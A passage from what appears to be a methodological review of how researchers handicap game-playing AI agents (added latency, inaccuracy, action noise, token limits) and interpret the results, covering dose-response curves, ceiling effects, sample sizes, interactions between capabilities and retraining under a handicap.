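In ROAR, for example, Wang and colleagues added waits of 250, 1,000 and 3,000 milliseconds to one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, as it played a game that moved every 250 milliseconds. They recorded the share of game steps for which the model had a new action ready.

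| Added wait | Median total latency | Steps with a new action | New actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 210 ms | 74% | 178 |
| 250 ms | 460 ms | 49% | 118 |
| 1,000 ms | 1,210 ms | 20% | 48 |
| 3,000 ms | 3,210 ms | 8% | 19 |

The last column is calculated from the share of steps, since the game runs at 240 steps a minute. At a latency of 1,210 milliseconds, the model had an action ready for about one step in five, as expected.

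On all the other steps, the character didn't move, turn or shoot. With the 1,000-millisecond wait, it was idle for 80% of the game, compared with 26% without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the experiment isolates latency as a direct cause of worse play. It does show that the wait caused the decline, since they changed nothing else on purpose, but it can't show how much of the decline came from old information and how much from standing still. To separate the two, they could have given the same model a queue of four steps, which adds 1,000 milliseconds without making its actions less frequent.

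The experimenter also chooses what the character does between actions. In RealtimeBench the last command stays in effect, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. An agent with the same wait in ROAR would stand still, which makes it less likely to fall off a cliff but easier to shoot.

### Response latency and action age

To describe a delay properly, an experimenter needs at least three times for every action: when the agent observed the game (*t*<sub>o</sub>), when its response arrived (*t*<sub>r</sub>) and when the game applied the action (*t*<sub>a</sub>). *The World Won't Wait* logs all three and defines two measures from them:

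$$\text{response latency} = t_r - t_o \qquad \text{action age} = t_a - t_o$$

An action's age when it takes effect exceeds the response latency whenever a finished response has to wait for the game's next move. In one recorded game of Snake, turning left was safe at move 201, and the model chose to do so. Its response took 824 milliseconds, longer than the 667 between moves, so the snake moved down once more before it could turn. At move 203 it turned left into a deadly decoy. If the model observed the board exactly at move 201, the action was 1,334 milliseconds old when it took effect, 510 more than the response latency.

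Action age can also vary within a single response. In the benchmark's Mario game, the model plans button presses for several future moments, and in the bird game it plans a schedule of wing flaps. The information behind a plan is older by the time of the last press than it was at the first.

A queue placed after the agent raises the action age but not the response latency, so a researcher who logged only the latency would see no handicap. Response time differs from both measures because it also includes the time until the agent next looks. In the example with the table, an action age of 1,200 milliseconds corresponds to an average response time of 1,300 or 1,800 milliseconds.

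### Checking the handicap

An experimenter can't tell from the handicap's setting how inaccurate or slow the agent was, so both need measuring during the games. An average isn't enough to describe speed. The language model MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median latency of 0.88 seconds in RealtimeBench's Mario game, but one response in twenty took 13.64 seconds or more. Adding a second to each response would more than double the median latency but hardly change the slowest responses.

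Wang and colleagues follow good practice in reporting the median and 90th percentile latency for every added wait in ROAR. However, both figures rise by exactly the added amount each time, to a tenth of a millisecond. The model's response times vary so much that separate measurements would be very unlikely to match the added waits this closely. The researchers probably measured the latency once and calculated the other figures by adding each wait. The share of steps with a new action is better evidence that the waits worked as intended.

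A handicap meant to affect only speed can also lower accuracy, so accuracy is worth measuring too. In ROAR, the 1,000-millisecond wait cut the model's shooting accuracy from 27% to 14%, presumably because targets had moved by the time it fired.

A sham condition checks whether the handicapping program itself harms the agent's play. The experimenter leaves the program in place but sets the handicap to zero (an empty queue, a wait of 0 milliseconds or an ε of 0), then compares the agent's results with those of an agent connected directly to the game. If the results don't match, the program may be accidentally adding a step of delay or resetting the network's memory, and every other result will include that error.

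ROAR reports a condition with no added wait, but it may not be a true sham. In the two levels without opposing agents, its figures for coins, turrets and deaths match the main experiment's exactly, including the margins of error. These are most likely the same games reported twice, in which case they don't test the code that adds the wait.

Another useful control for a wait is to add the full 1,000 milliseconds but pause the game while the agent waits. The delay then doesn't affect the game, so the agent should do as well as it did without the delay. If it does worse, the wait is causing some other problem, such as requests timing out.

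This control, like any comparison between a paused and a live clock, assumes that pausing doesn't change the game itself. But commercial games aren't built to stop and start many times a second, and their physics might behave differently if they do. Pausing does make the delay from a queue more exact, because the agent's computing time no longer counts and every action is late by the same number of steps.

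*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) tested this for its own system, a model that plays many different commercial games. The software controls the computer clock that a game reads, so it can freeze the game while the model chooses its next action. To check for side effects, the researchers recorded people playing several games for five minutes each, in parts where the same actions should always have the same result. They then replayed the actions from the same starting point, once in real time and once with frequent pauses of random length.

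Neither replay, with or without pauses, followed the original for the full five minutes. The replays visibly drifted from it after about one minute in games with continuous controls, such as a joystick, and after about three minutes in games with only buttons. But the drift began at the same time in both replays, so Magne and colleagues attributed it to small errors that build up in any replay.

This test is sensible and easy for other researchers to copy, but it can detect only fairly large effects. Once the unpaused replay has drifted, it can no longer serve as a comparison for the paused one, so a slow effect of pausing could go unnoticed. The researchers also chose stretches without random enemy behaviour, although a handicapped agent has to fight enemies. The method works only for games that read the time from the system clock. It would fail in an online match because the server would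 keep running while the player's copy of the game was paused.

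## How do results under a handicap show which capability matters?

An experimenter can find out which capability an agent's wins depend on by handicapping each capability by several amounts and comparing how quickly the results get worse. The comparison is difficult because an agent that wins nearly every game can lose a lot of strength before its win rate falls, and an agent that copes well with either of two handicaps alone may play very badly with both together.

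### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots win probability against the size of the handicap, or dose. The curve can appear to have a threshold, meaning a largest dose that does no harm, even where there is none. For the Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues, the threshold seems to lie between a response time of 375 milliseconds, which made no difference, and one of 448 milliseconds, which did.

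A hypothetical agent starts 800 Elo points ahead of its opponent and loses 100 points for every 100 milliseconds of added delay.

| Added delay | Elo lead | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 800 | 99.0% |
| 100 ms | 700 | 98.3% |
| 200 ms | 600 | 96.9% |
| 300 ms | 500 | 94.7% |
| 400 ms | 400 | 90.9% |
| 500 ms | 300 | 84.9% |
| 600 ms | 200 | 76.0% |
| 700 ms | 100 | 64.0% |
| 800 ms | 0 | 50.0% |

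The first 100 milliseconds of delay reduce this agent's strength as much as the last 100 do, but its win rate barely falls at first. If a researcher played 100 games at each delay setting and the results were close to these averages, the drop in win rate would first be too large to attribute to chance at 400 milliseconds. With 1,000 games per setting, this would happen at 200 milliseconds, and with 10,000, at 100 milliseconds.

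The spacing of the doses also affects how much delay the agent appears to tolerate. With 100 games per setting, a researcher who tested only 250 and 500 milliseconds would report that the agent tolerates 250, while one who tested every 100 milliseconds would report 300. Both would get different answers if they decided in advance how large a drop counts. The agent has lost five percentage points by about 320 milliseconds and ten by about 440.

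Toxicologists had the same problem when they summarised a study by the highest dose at which they found no harm. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, this dose depends on which doses the researchers chose and how many animals they tested, and small studies tend to put it too high. For outcomes that either happen or don't, as with a win or a loss, the average effect at the supposedly harmless dose is close to 10%.

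EFSA prefers that the researcher first choose a size of effect that would matter, then fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose that causes that effect, with a range of uncertainty. For the invented agent, the result would be a delay of about 320 milliseconds for a drop of five percentage points in win rate. Playing more games would narrow the range around that delay, whereas it would steadily lower the apparent threshold. The method requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, so EFSA averages over a set of candidate shapes.

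### Agents that win too often

The curve starts flat because of a ceiling effect: the agent gets weaker but still wins almost every game. Suppose a researcher slows one agent, whose win rate falls from 99% to 90%, and makes another agent's aim less accurate, so that its win rate falls from 55% to 46%. Both win rates drop by nine percentage points, but the first agent loses about 417 Elo points and the second only about 63.

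The simplest remedy is a better opponent, because the same loss of strength changes the win rate more when the two sides are evenly matched. A loss of 10 Elo points lowers a 50% win rate by about 1.4 percentage points, but a 99% win rate by less than 0.06. However, a better opponent may also play differently, which would slightly change what the experiment measures.

### How many games are enough?

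The standard error measures how far a win rate is likely to stray from the true win probability by luck. For *n* independent games and a win probability of *P*, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the approximate standard error in Elo.

| Win probability | 100 games | 1,000 games | 100 games, in Elo | 1,000 games, in Elo |
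|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 35 | 11 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.9 points | 58 | 18 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 175 | 55 |

Win rates near 99% have the smallest error in percentage points but the largest error in Elo. Measuring a handicap's effect also requires estimating two win rates, with the handicap and without it, so the error in the difference is about 1.4 times the error in each. With win rates near 90% and 100 games per condition, a drop has to exceed about eight percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 games per condition, about 2.6 points is enough.

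The formula fails for an agent that wins every game, because it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is unreliable well before that point. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual error bars for large samples.) In their simulations with 100 results each, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which is hardly more work to compute. For 100 wins out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

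A rule of thumb also gives an upper limit on the loss rate of an agent that has won every game. If an agent loses each game with probability *q*, its chance of winning *n* in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use this "rule of 3" to limit their estimate of the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. A game-playing agent with 100 straight wins could still have a loss rate of up to 3%, and one with 1,000 straight wins could have a loss rate of up to 0.3%.

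An agent can win every test game even when a handicap has made it much weaker. For example, if a handicap cuts its lead over its opponent from 1,000 Elo points to 700, it still has about a one-in-six chance of winning all 100 test games.

A researcher can get more out of the same number of games by pairing them. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) does this for an agent that plays several versions of the same game. In that game, the random seed fixes everything that the player doesn't control, so the researchers could run the agent under two sets of rules on the same seeds. They then ignored all the seeds with the same result under both and compared only the rest:

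$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of games won under only one of the two sets of rules, and a *z* above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose an intact agent wins 900 games out of 1,000 and a slowed copy wins 880. If the two sets of games are treated as separate samples, the results are too close to tell apart (*z* is about 1.4). But if the games were paired, and only the intact agent won in 30 pairs while only the slowed copy won in 10, *z* is 3.2 and the difference is clear. Pairing helps less in a fast shooter, because a small delay soon makes the two games diverge until they share little except the map.

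### Wins or winning margins?

The score often shows a loss of strength that the win rate does not. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, point out that the ordinary Elo system gives a team the same credit for winning by one point as for winning by ten. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) addresses this limitation by adjusting its ratings so that a 4–0 win counts for more than a 1–0 win.

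Suppose an agent wins by ten flags on average, with a standard deviation of four, and a handicap cuts its average lead to eight. If the margins follow a bell curve, its win rate falls only from 99.4% to 97.7%. Playing 100 games per condition would probably not detect that change, but it would very likely detect the two-flag drop in the average lead, which is three and a half standard errors.

Moreland and Superdock keep Elo but change the definition of a win. They give teams a separate rating for each margin. For one rating, for example, only a victory by more than ten points might count as a win. A researcher could avoid the ceiling in the same way. The agent in the example wins by more than ten flags in half its games when intact and in 31% when handicapped.

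Margins also have a weakness. Agents usually learn to win rather than to maximize their lead, so a team that is three flags up may sensibly stop attacking. A handicap could then shrink the margin without putting any wins at risk. Win rate and margin can also disagree about who is better. At human accuracy, the Capture the Flag agents won more often than people but not by more flags. It is safest to report both measures and to decide before the games which one to base the conclusion on.

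### When two capabilities cover for each other

Testing one handicap at a time can make two important capabilities look unimportant. The following win rates are invented.

| | Normal aim | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal speed** | 95% | 88% |
| **Slow** | 90% | 60% |

Slowing the agent lowers its win rate by five percentage points, and spoiling its aim lowers it by seven. With both handicaps, the agent wins 60% of its games, 23 points below the roughly 83% expected from adding the two separate losses. This extra loss is called an interaction. A researcher who tested each handicap only on its own would miss it and conclude that neither speed nor aim matters much.

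An interaction like this arises when either capability can make up for the lack of the other. A fast agent that misses can fire again before the opponent responds, and a slow one with good aim may need only one shot. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for one who is missing, but nobody can cover for the whole string section.

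One way to divide the total loss of 35 points between speed and accuracy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The researcher imposes the handicaps one after the other, in every possible order, and averages the drops that each one causes. Slowness costs 5 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, while inaccuracy costs 7 or 30:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{(95-90)+(88-60)}{2} = 16.5$$

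$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{(95-88)+(90-60)}{2} = 18.5$$

The two values add up to the full 35 points and give a much better idea of how much the agent needs these capabilities than the original 5 and 7 did. But with only two handicaps, the rule splits the interaction equally, adding 11.5 points to each value, so it can't change which capability ranks higher. Accuracy still leads by two points, and that lead would be only just distinguishable from chance with about 1,900 games in each single-handicap condition.

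The average gain of 18.5 points from better aim can also mislead anyone who wants to improve the agent. In the table, better aim adds 7 points for a fast agent and 30 for a slow one, so a developer needs to know which of the two they have.

Some of the interaction arises because win rates can't exceed 100%. If the Elo losses from the two handicaps simply added up, the agent would win about 78% of its games under both, rather than the 83% predicted by adding the drops in win rate. Most of the gap between 83% and the observed 60% remains, so these capabilities do compensate for each other, but a smaller interaction could disappear when converted to Elo.

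With three or more capabilities, looking at combinations can also change their ranking. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. A handicap leaves the network unchanged, but the problem of dividing credit is the same. Cutting one connection, from a neuron back to itself, hurt the score more than cutting any other single connection. Yet removing the whole neuron, including this connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

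Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the neuron stood for the choice to do nothing, and that its connection to itself kept its activity low. Without that connection, a signal from elsewhere in the network raised its activity and the agent froze. When they also cut the incoming signal, the score recovered. The neuron ranked as the most important in the network by Shapley value, estimated from 1,000 random orders of removal, although removing it alone had suggested that it hardly mattered.

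A second handicap could similarly cancel out the first. For instance, an agent with poor aim may lose games because it keeps starting fights, and slowing it down might keep it out of some of them. The Shapley value wouldn't explain this. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that it measures how much each part contributes, not what the part does, and they had to examine the network's activity to find the mechanism.

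Testing every combination of handicaps soon requires many games. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five common additions to language-model agents on and off, including access to tools, a memory and instructions to plan, which required 32 combinations. Testing five handicaps this way would also require 32 combinations, or 32,000 games at 1,000 games per combination, with each handicap tested at only one strength.

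Liu also found that a formula that sums a fixed effect for each addition, with no interactions, explained 92% of the variation between combinations on one set of questions. This is weak evidence that one-at-a-time tests are good enough, because the agents averaged 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. A formula that estimated only the effect of tools accurately would already fit well, and it could still be badly wrong about the other four additions.

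### Is 100 milliseconds more than ten points of accuracy?

Suppose an agent wins fewer games with a 100-millisecond delay than with its accuracy reduced by ten percentage points. This doesn't show that speed matters more, because the delay may be the larger handicap. Milliseconds and percentage points have no common unit, so the researcher has to choose a scale for comparing them.

One way to compare handicaps is to measure each as a share of the gap between agents and people. In Capture the Flag, the agents were 32 percentage points more accurate than people and 394 milliseconds faster to a successful tag, so ten points of accuracy is 31% of the gap and 100 milliseconds is 25%. The most severe accuracy handicap reported by Jaderberg and colleagues equaled 125% of the gap and lowered win probability by 10 percentage points, while the longest delay equaled only 55% and lowered it by 15. However,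 because the researchers produced both handicaps by discarding tags, these results do not establish that speed matters more than accuracy.

The gap between the agent and humans is the right scale for judging whether a handicap would remove the agent's advantage over people, but it doesn't help explain why the agent wins some games and loses others. Answering that question requires comparing the handicap with the agent's ordinary variation. If its response time typically varies by 20 milliseconds from game to game and its accuracy by five points, a change of 100 milliseconds is extreme, while a change of ten points is fairly ordinary.

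A developer is more likely to care about how much time and money each improvement takes. If a faster processor would save 100 milliseconds next week, while ten points of accuracy would take a month of training, it may be better to improve speed even if accuracy wins more games. That choice depends on the engineering budget as much as on the agent, and it changes whenever hardware gets cheaper.

A researcher can also avoid choosing a scale by finding doses that do equal damage. According to EFSA, toxicologists use benchmark doses to compare the potency of chemicals in this way. A researcher might find that 100 milliseconds of delay and a 20-point drop in accuracy each lower an agent's rating by 100 Elo points. This exchange rate is useful for deciding whether to accept a slower but more accurate version of the agent. But it doesn't settle which capability matters more, and it may differ for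 an agent that is already slow.

### Different opponents and different agents

A capability that is vital against one opponent can be useless against another. The clearest case is fetch, the version of Capture the Flag without opponents, where an agent could collect just as many flags without tagging anyone. In a contest between two agents, slowing the stronger one also improves the weaker one's results, even though the weaker one plays no better.

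Which capability matters most also depends on the kind of task. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides the credit for language-model agents' results among planning, reasoning and action. On geometry problems, carrying out each step precisely mattered more than planning.

Whether a change helps or hurts can depend on the agent's design. In Liu's experiments, asking a small tool-using language model to check its own work lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. The same request raised a much larger model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, although Liu ran that test only once, on 100 questions.

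*Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents* (Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that design matters for game-playing agents. The paper tested six programs that can play many simple video games, and made some of their actions go wrong. These programs are planners, which choose a move by trying out possible futures in a simulator of the game, called a forward model. Four had won rounds of an annual competition, and the other two, OLMCTS and RHGA, were examples that the organisers supplied to entrants.

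Planners like these already face a time limit. According to *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the competition allows 40 milliseconds per move. A program that takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds loses that move, and one that takes more than 50 is disqualified. The robustness study kept this limit and changed only the reliability of actions and simulations and some of the scoring.

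Each planner played each of four games 500 times under every condition. In one condition, both the real game and the simulator replaced a quarter of the planner's actions with different, randomly chosen ones, so the planner could take the risk into account. In another, the real game did this but the simulator did not. In a third, the real game worked correctly but the simulator was faulty. The table gives each planner's average win rate over the four games, with its rank in brackets.

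| Planner | No noise | Noise in game and simulator | Noise in game only | Noise in simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89.0% (1st) | 49.8% (6th) | 40.3% (4th) | 63.8% (2nd) |
| YBCRIBER | 89.4% (2nd) | 49.0% (3rd) | 46.5% (2nd) | 77.2% (3rd) |
| Return42 | 81.6% (3rd) | 50.7% (2nd) | 34.0% (5th) | 38.5% (6th) |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7% (joint 4th) | 53.7% (5th) | 49.8% (3rd) | 64.1% (4th) |
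| OLMCTS | 82.5% (joint 4th) | 74.8% (1st) | 68.5% (1st) | 83.1% (1st) |
| RHGA | 78.1% (6th) | 53.7% (4th) | 42.2% (6th) | 57.0% (5th) |

OLETS fell from first place to last when both the game and the simulator were noisy. OLMCTS, one of the two examples, rose to first in all three conditions, so a competition held with unreliable controls would have had a different winner.

The rankings exaggerate the change somewhat. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues ranked the planners separately in each game, mainly by win rate, and awarded points for each place as in Formula 1. By average win rate alone, OLMCTS was already third without noise. When OLETS came last, it won about as often as Return42 and YBCRIBER, which came second and third. But OLMCTS's lead of more than 20 percentage points over every other planner in that condition is far too large to be luck.

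When only the real game was noisy, every planner did worse than when the simulator was noisy too. OLMCTS's win rate fell 14 percentage points below normal. (The study's text gives this loss as 20.5 points, which doesn't match its tables.) Planners apparently cope better with noise when their simulator includes it.

It is less clear why OLMCTS held up so well. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that planners do better under noise if they evaluate a position only by its score and whether the game is won or lost. RHGA's results are strong evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. RHGA evaluates positions with the same function as OLMCTS, yet it lost 24 points when both the game and the simulator were noisy, while OLMCTS lost fewer than 8.

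RHGA and OLMCTS differ in how they search. RHGA looks for a good sequence of seven actions. If a quarter of actions go wrong, only 13% of such sequences run as intended in the simulator, so a good plan will often look bad by chance. OLMCTS averages the results of many simulations that start with the same move, which probably removes much of the effect of chance.

The researchers also suggest that Return42 and YOLOBOT did worse because they include methods that search for a single best path. But both programs are designed to use those methods only in games without randomness, and all four games in the study have some randomness. Unless the programs misclassified the games, these methods shouldn't have been running.

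A similar reversal occurred in the Atari game Asterix. The memorising program, the Brute, outscored two learning agents when the controls were reliable, but it came last when Machado and colleagues trained and tested all three with sticky actions.

Ceiling effects complicate the planner results as well. In Aliens, a game like Space Invaders, all six planners won at least 97% of the time without noise, so their ranking in that game depended heavily on their scores and how quickly they won. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues also tested only one noise level, 25%, which they deliberately set high. They left the question of how much noise it takes to change the ranking to later work.

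## Why is the result a lower bound, and what does retraining change?

A frozen agent's win rate under a handicap is a lower bound on how well an agent could play with that handicap, because the frozen agent hasn't trained with it. In the experiments that allow a full comparison, retraining recovered between half and nine tenths of the lost strength. A large drop in a frozen agent's win rate is therefore poor evidence that the game requires the missing capability.

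### A lower bound on what?

Jaderberg and colleagues attach this caveat to both of their Capture the Flag tests, because the results depended on how well the agents generalised beyond their training conditions. In the tests, many of the agents' tags stopped working for no reason they could see.

The argument for the bound is short. Let *W*(agent, handicap) be the agent's win probability against a fixed opponent, *F* the frozen agent and *h* the handicap. The best possible player with the handicap could always copy the frozen agent's rule for choosing actions, so its win probability, *W*\*(*h*), can't be lower:

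$$W^*(h) \ge W(F,h)$$

This holds for true win probabilities. For a measured win rate, the lower end of its confidence interval is a safer bound.

The Capture the Flag study also directly compares agents playing inside and outside their training conditions. In fetch, the version without opponents, agents trained only on fetch scored 44 flags per match, while agents of the same design that had never trained on it scored 37. Removing the opponents isn't a handicap, but the result shows the same effect, in that the score without training on fetch understated what the design could do by about a sixth.

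The frozen result is a lower bound only if the question is what winning the game requires. If the question is what this agent relies on, the frozen test measures that directly, and a retrained agent would be the wrong one to test.

### Splitting the drop in two

Let *R* be an agent retrained with the handicap, and let 0 stand for no handicap. The frozen agent's total drop in win probability is then the sum of two parts:

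$$W(F,0)-W(F,h)=\underbrace{[W(F,0)-W(R,h)]}_{\text{loss that remains}}+\underbrace{[W(R,h)-W(F,h)]}_{\text{gain from retraining}}$$

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games with normal aim and 40% when a researcher cuts its accuracy from 80% to 50% without retraining it. A version trained at 50% accuracy wins 75%. Retraining recovers 35 of the 50 percentage points lost and leaves a drop of 15, so most of the original drop came from habits the agent could have changed.

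The share of the loss that retraining recovers depends on the scale. It is 70% in percentage points but 58% in Elo, where the frozen agent loses about 452 points and retraining recovers 261 of them.

Retraining also gives an agent more practice, which might have made it better anyway. A fair comparison needs a control agent that gets the same extra training without the handicap. If the control wins 94% of its games normally and 44% with its aim spoiled, its drop is still 50 points, but getting used to the handicap now recovers only 31 of them, and 19 remain after retraining.

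Retraining takes a lot of compute. Each Capture the Flag agent trained for about 450,000 games, in a population of 30 agents that learned together. Testing a frozen agent at one more level of accuracy might take 1,000 games, but a proper retrained comparison would require repeating the whole training run at that level.

### What each outcome shows

An agent that wins without a capability proves that winning without it is possible. If the agent loses, it might still be able to win without the capability by playing differently, and retraining helps to check this. The table lists the possible results against a single opponent.

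| Frozen agent | Retrained agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Still wins | Still wins | The game doesn't require the lost capability |
| Still wins | Loses | The game doesn't require it, and the retraining failed |
| Loses | Wins | The frozen agent relied on it, but the game doesn't require it |
| Loses | Loses | Either the game requires it or the retraining failed |

The second row may look odd, but training doesn't always find a good policy, even when one exists. A handicap can make learning harder as well as playing. If an agent with poor aim hardly ever lands a tag early in training, it gets few chances to learn what tagging is good for. A retrained agent's win rate is therefore another lower bound on the best possible play, and the better of the two results is the one to use:

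$$W^*(h) \ge \max\{W(F,h),\,W(R,h)\}$$

It follows that the "loss that remains" may still be too large. A better training method could shrink it further.

When both agents lose, a researcher can look for someone else who wins under the same limits. People are useful for this because they react slowly. If a person with ordinary reactions beats an agent with a similar delay, the delay can't be the only reason the agent lost.

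### Agents that trained with a delay

DeepMind's later Capture the Flag agents were trained from the start with a lag of 267 milliseconds, or four of their decision steps. Unlike the delay in the frozen test, this lag applied to everything the agents saw. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents.

This is better evidence that the agents didn't need fast reactions to beat people, because here the opponents were people and the delay affected the whole game. But the agents may still have been quicker than people. If they responded to what they saw as promptly as the original agents did, they would have tagged an opponent about 500 milliseconds after it appeared, compared with 627 milliseconds for people.

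The result also can't be split into the two parts of the formula. That would require games between people of the same standard and the original agents, with the same lag but no further training. DeepMind's announcement doesn't include results from such games. The earlier delay test can't fill the gap because the opponents were bots.

Training with a delay doesn't always work this well. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a widely used learning system, on six Atari games, with delays from zero to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games and had mixed results in Ms. Pacman. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, agents that trained for a day against the game's strongest built-in opponent also learned more slowly and ended up much weaker as the delay grew to 250 milliseconds.

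The difficulty is that a delayed agent doesn't know what the game will look like when its action takes effect. In Melee, a character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a hit, and the right move depends on which one it is. The agent can work some of this out from the actions it has already sent, but there are many possible sequences of them. If the agent has |*A*| possible actions and a delay of *d* steps, the number of situations it has to tell apart grows by a factor of

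$$|A|^d$$

With the 540 actions of the Capture the Flag agents and a delay of four steps, that is about 85 billion. This helps explain why ordinary training may fail, although the figure overstates the problem for a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike without having seen them all. DeepMind's agents did learn to play well with that delay.

To compensate for the delay, Firoiu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the next state of the game from a state and an action. Starting from the old state that the agent sees, this network applies each action still waiting to take effect, in order, to estimate the state in which the new action will take effect. The agent then chooses its action for that estimated state. The researchers also changed training so that an action got credit only for rewards that came after it had taken effect.

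They tested the agents against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and ranked 41st in the world.

| Delay | Prediction | Days trained | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | 6 steps | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (about 242 ms) | 7 steps | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If the researchers had tried only the agent without prediction, a delay of 208 milliseconds would have seemed to rule out beating a player of this standard. The predictive agent won three games with the same delay and less than half the training time. The first agent's result was clearly a poor guide to what a player could achieve with that delay, as Professor Pro had already shown by beating that agent with human reactions.

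The matches alone are too few to show that prediction helped. If the two agents with a six-step delay had been equally good, the predictive one would still have had about a 15% chance of getting all three wins. Stronger evidence comes from training agents against each other with a four-step delay. The agent that predicted all four steps beat the others, including one that predicted only two, by a wide margin.

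Against the built-in opponent, though, the predictive agents did slightly worse after the same training time. Firoiu and colleagues think this opponent was so predictable that a simpler agent could learn to exploit it sooner. Prediction also takes time to compute, and an agent with nine steps of delay and nine of prediction could no longer keep up with the game.

### Training with and without a running clock

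Two studies from 2026 come closer to the comparison that the formula requires. Both trained some agents in a world that paused while they thought and others in a world that kept running, then tested both groups without pauses. In this test, the agents trained with pauses are the frozen agents, and losing the pauses is their handicap.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play versions of Frogger and Snake. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces one by one. The game advanced each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action.

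The table gives win rates for a Frogger task in which the frog must cross a road full of cars and return to its starting square. The agents had trained only on other versions of Frogger.

| Tokens per game step | Trained on a paused clock | Trained to answer within the limit | Trained on a running clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
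| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

At 200 tokens per step, the agent trained on a paused clock lost 92% of its games, all because a car hit it while it was still thinking. With unlimited time it would presumably have won nearly every game, so training on a running clock seems to have recovered about 84 of those 92 percentage points. This agent could reason about traffic well enough but hadn't learned when to stop thinking and move.

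The middle column shows a less successful kind of retraining. These agents had to give an action before the tokens ran out, and they always did. But at 200 tokens or fewer, they lost nearly three quarters of their games through bad moves. They had learned to act on time but thought less clearly as a result. The more successful agents could let a step pass when it was safe and think for longer.

Schneider and colleagues also added the parts of their training method one at a time. In Snake, with 100 tokens per step, the agent trained on a paused clock earned 3% of the available reward. Training on a running clock raised this to 54%. Inserting each new view of the board into the model's text while it was still thinking raised it to 57%, and starting with a slow clock and speeding it up during training raised it to 90%.

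Without that last change, a researcher would have greatly overestimated the harm from the time limit. The agents that started on a slow clock trained for the same 640 steps as the others. Their clock began at 1,600 tokens per game step and sped up every 40 training steps, so most of their training was on an easier game than the one in the test. They still played the test game much better than agents trained under full time pressure throughout.

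Retraining alone didn't produce all of the improvement. The model could also see new positions while it was thinking, which made the handicap itself milder. At 200 tokens per step, this change raised the reward in Snake from 56% to 94%. To measure the effect of seeing new positions separately, the researchers would have to give the same updates to the agent trained with the clock paused, without training it to use them.

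*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of results for a much simpler problem. An agent receives a task with a deadline and chooses one of five ways of thinking about it, which take from 0.2 to 5 seconds. Slower thinking is more likely to succeed if it finishes in time. The agent faces a single task in one version and ten in a row in another, where time spent on an early task can make it miss later deadlines.

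They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, on hard mathematics problems. One version earned a reward for any correct answer, while the other earned it only for correct answers within a token limit that varied by problem. The handicap in the last row of the table is a limit of 1,000 tokens.

| Test | Frozen, no handicap | Frozen, with handicap | Retrained, with handicap | Loss that remains | Gain from retraining |
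|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 75.6% | 16.1% | 46.7% | 28.9 points | 30.6 points |
| Ten tasks | 76.0% | 8.4% | 50.1% | 25.9 points | 41.7 points |
| Mathematics | 78.6% | 28.4% | 73.3% | 5.3 points | 44.9 points |

These are success rates rather than wins against an opponent, but the same formula applies. In mathematics, nearly all the loss came from the model's habit of writing at length. The model that had never been penalised for length wrote almost 1,900 tokens on average even when told that time was urgent, while the retrained one wrote fewer than 500 and was about as accurate. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the two models did equally well, so retraining had no loss to recover.

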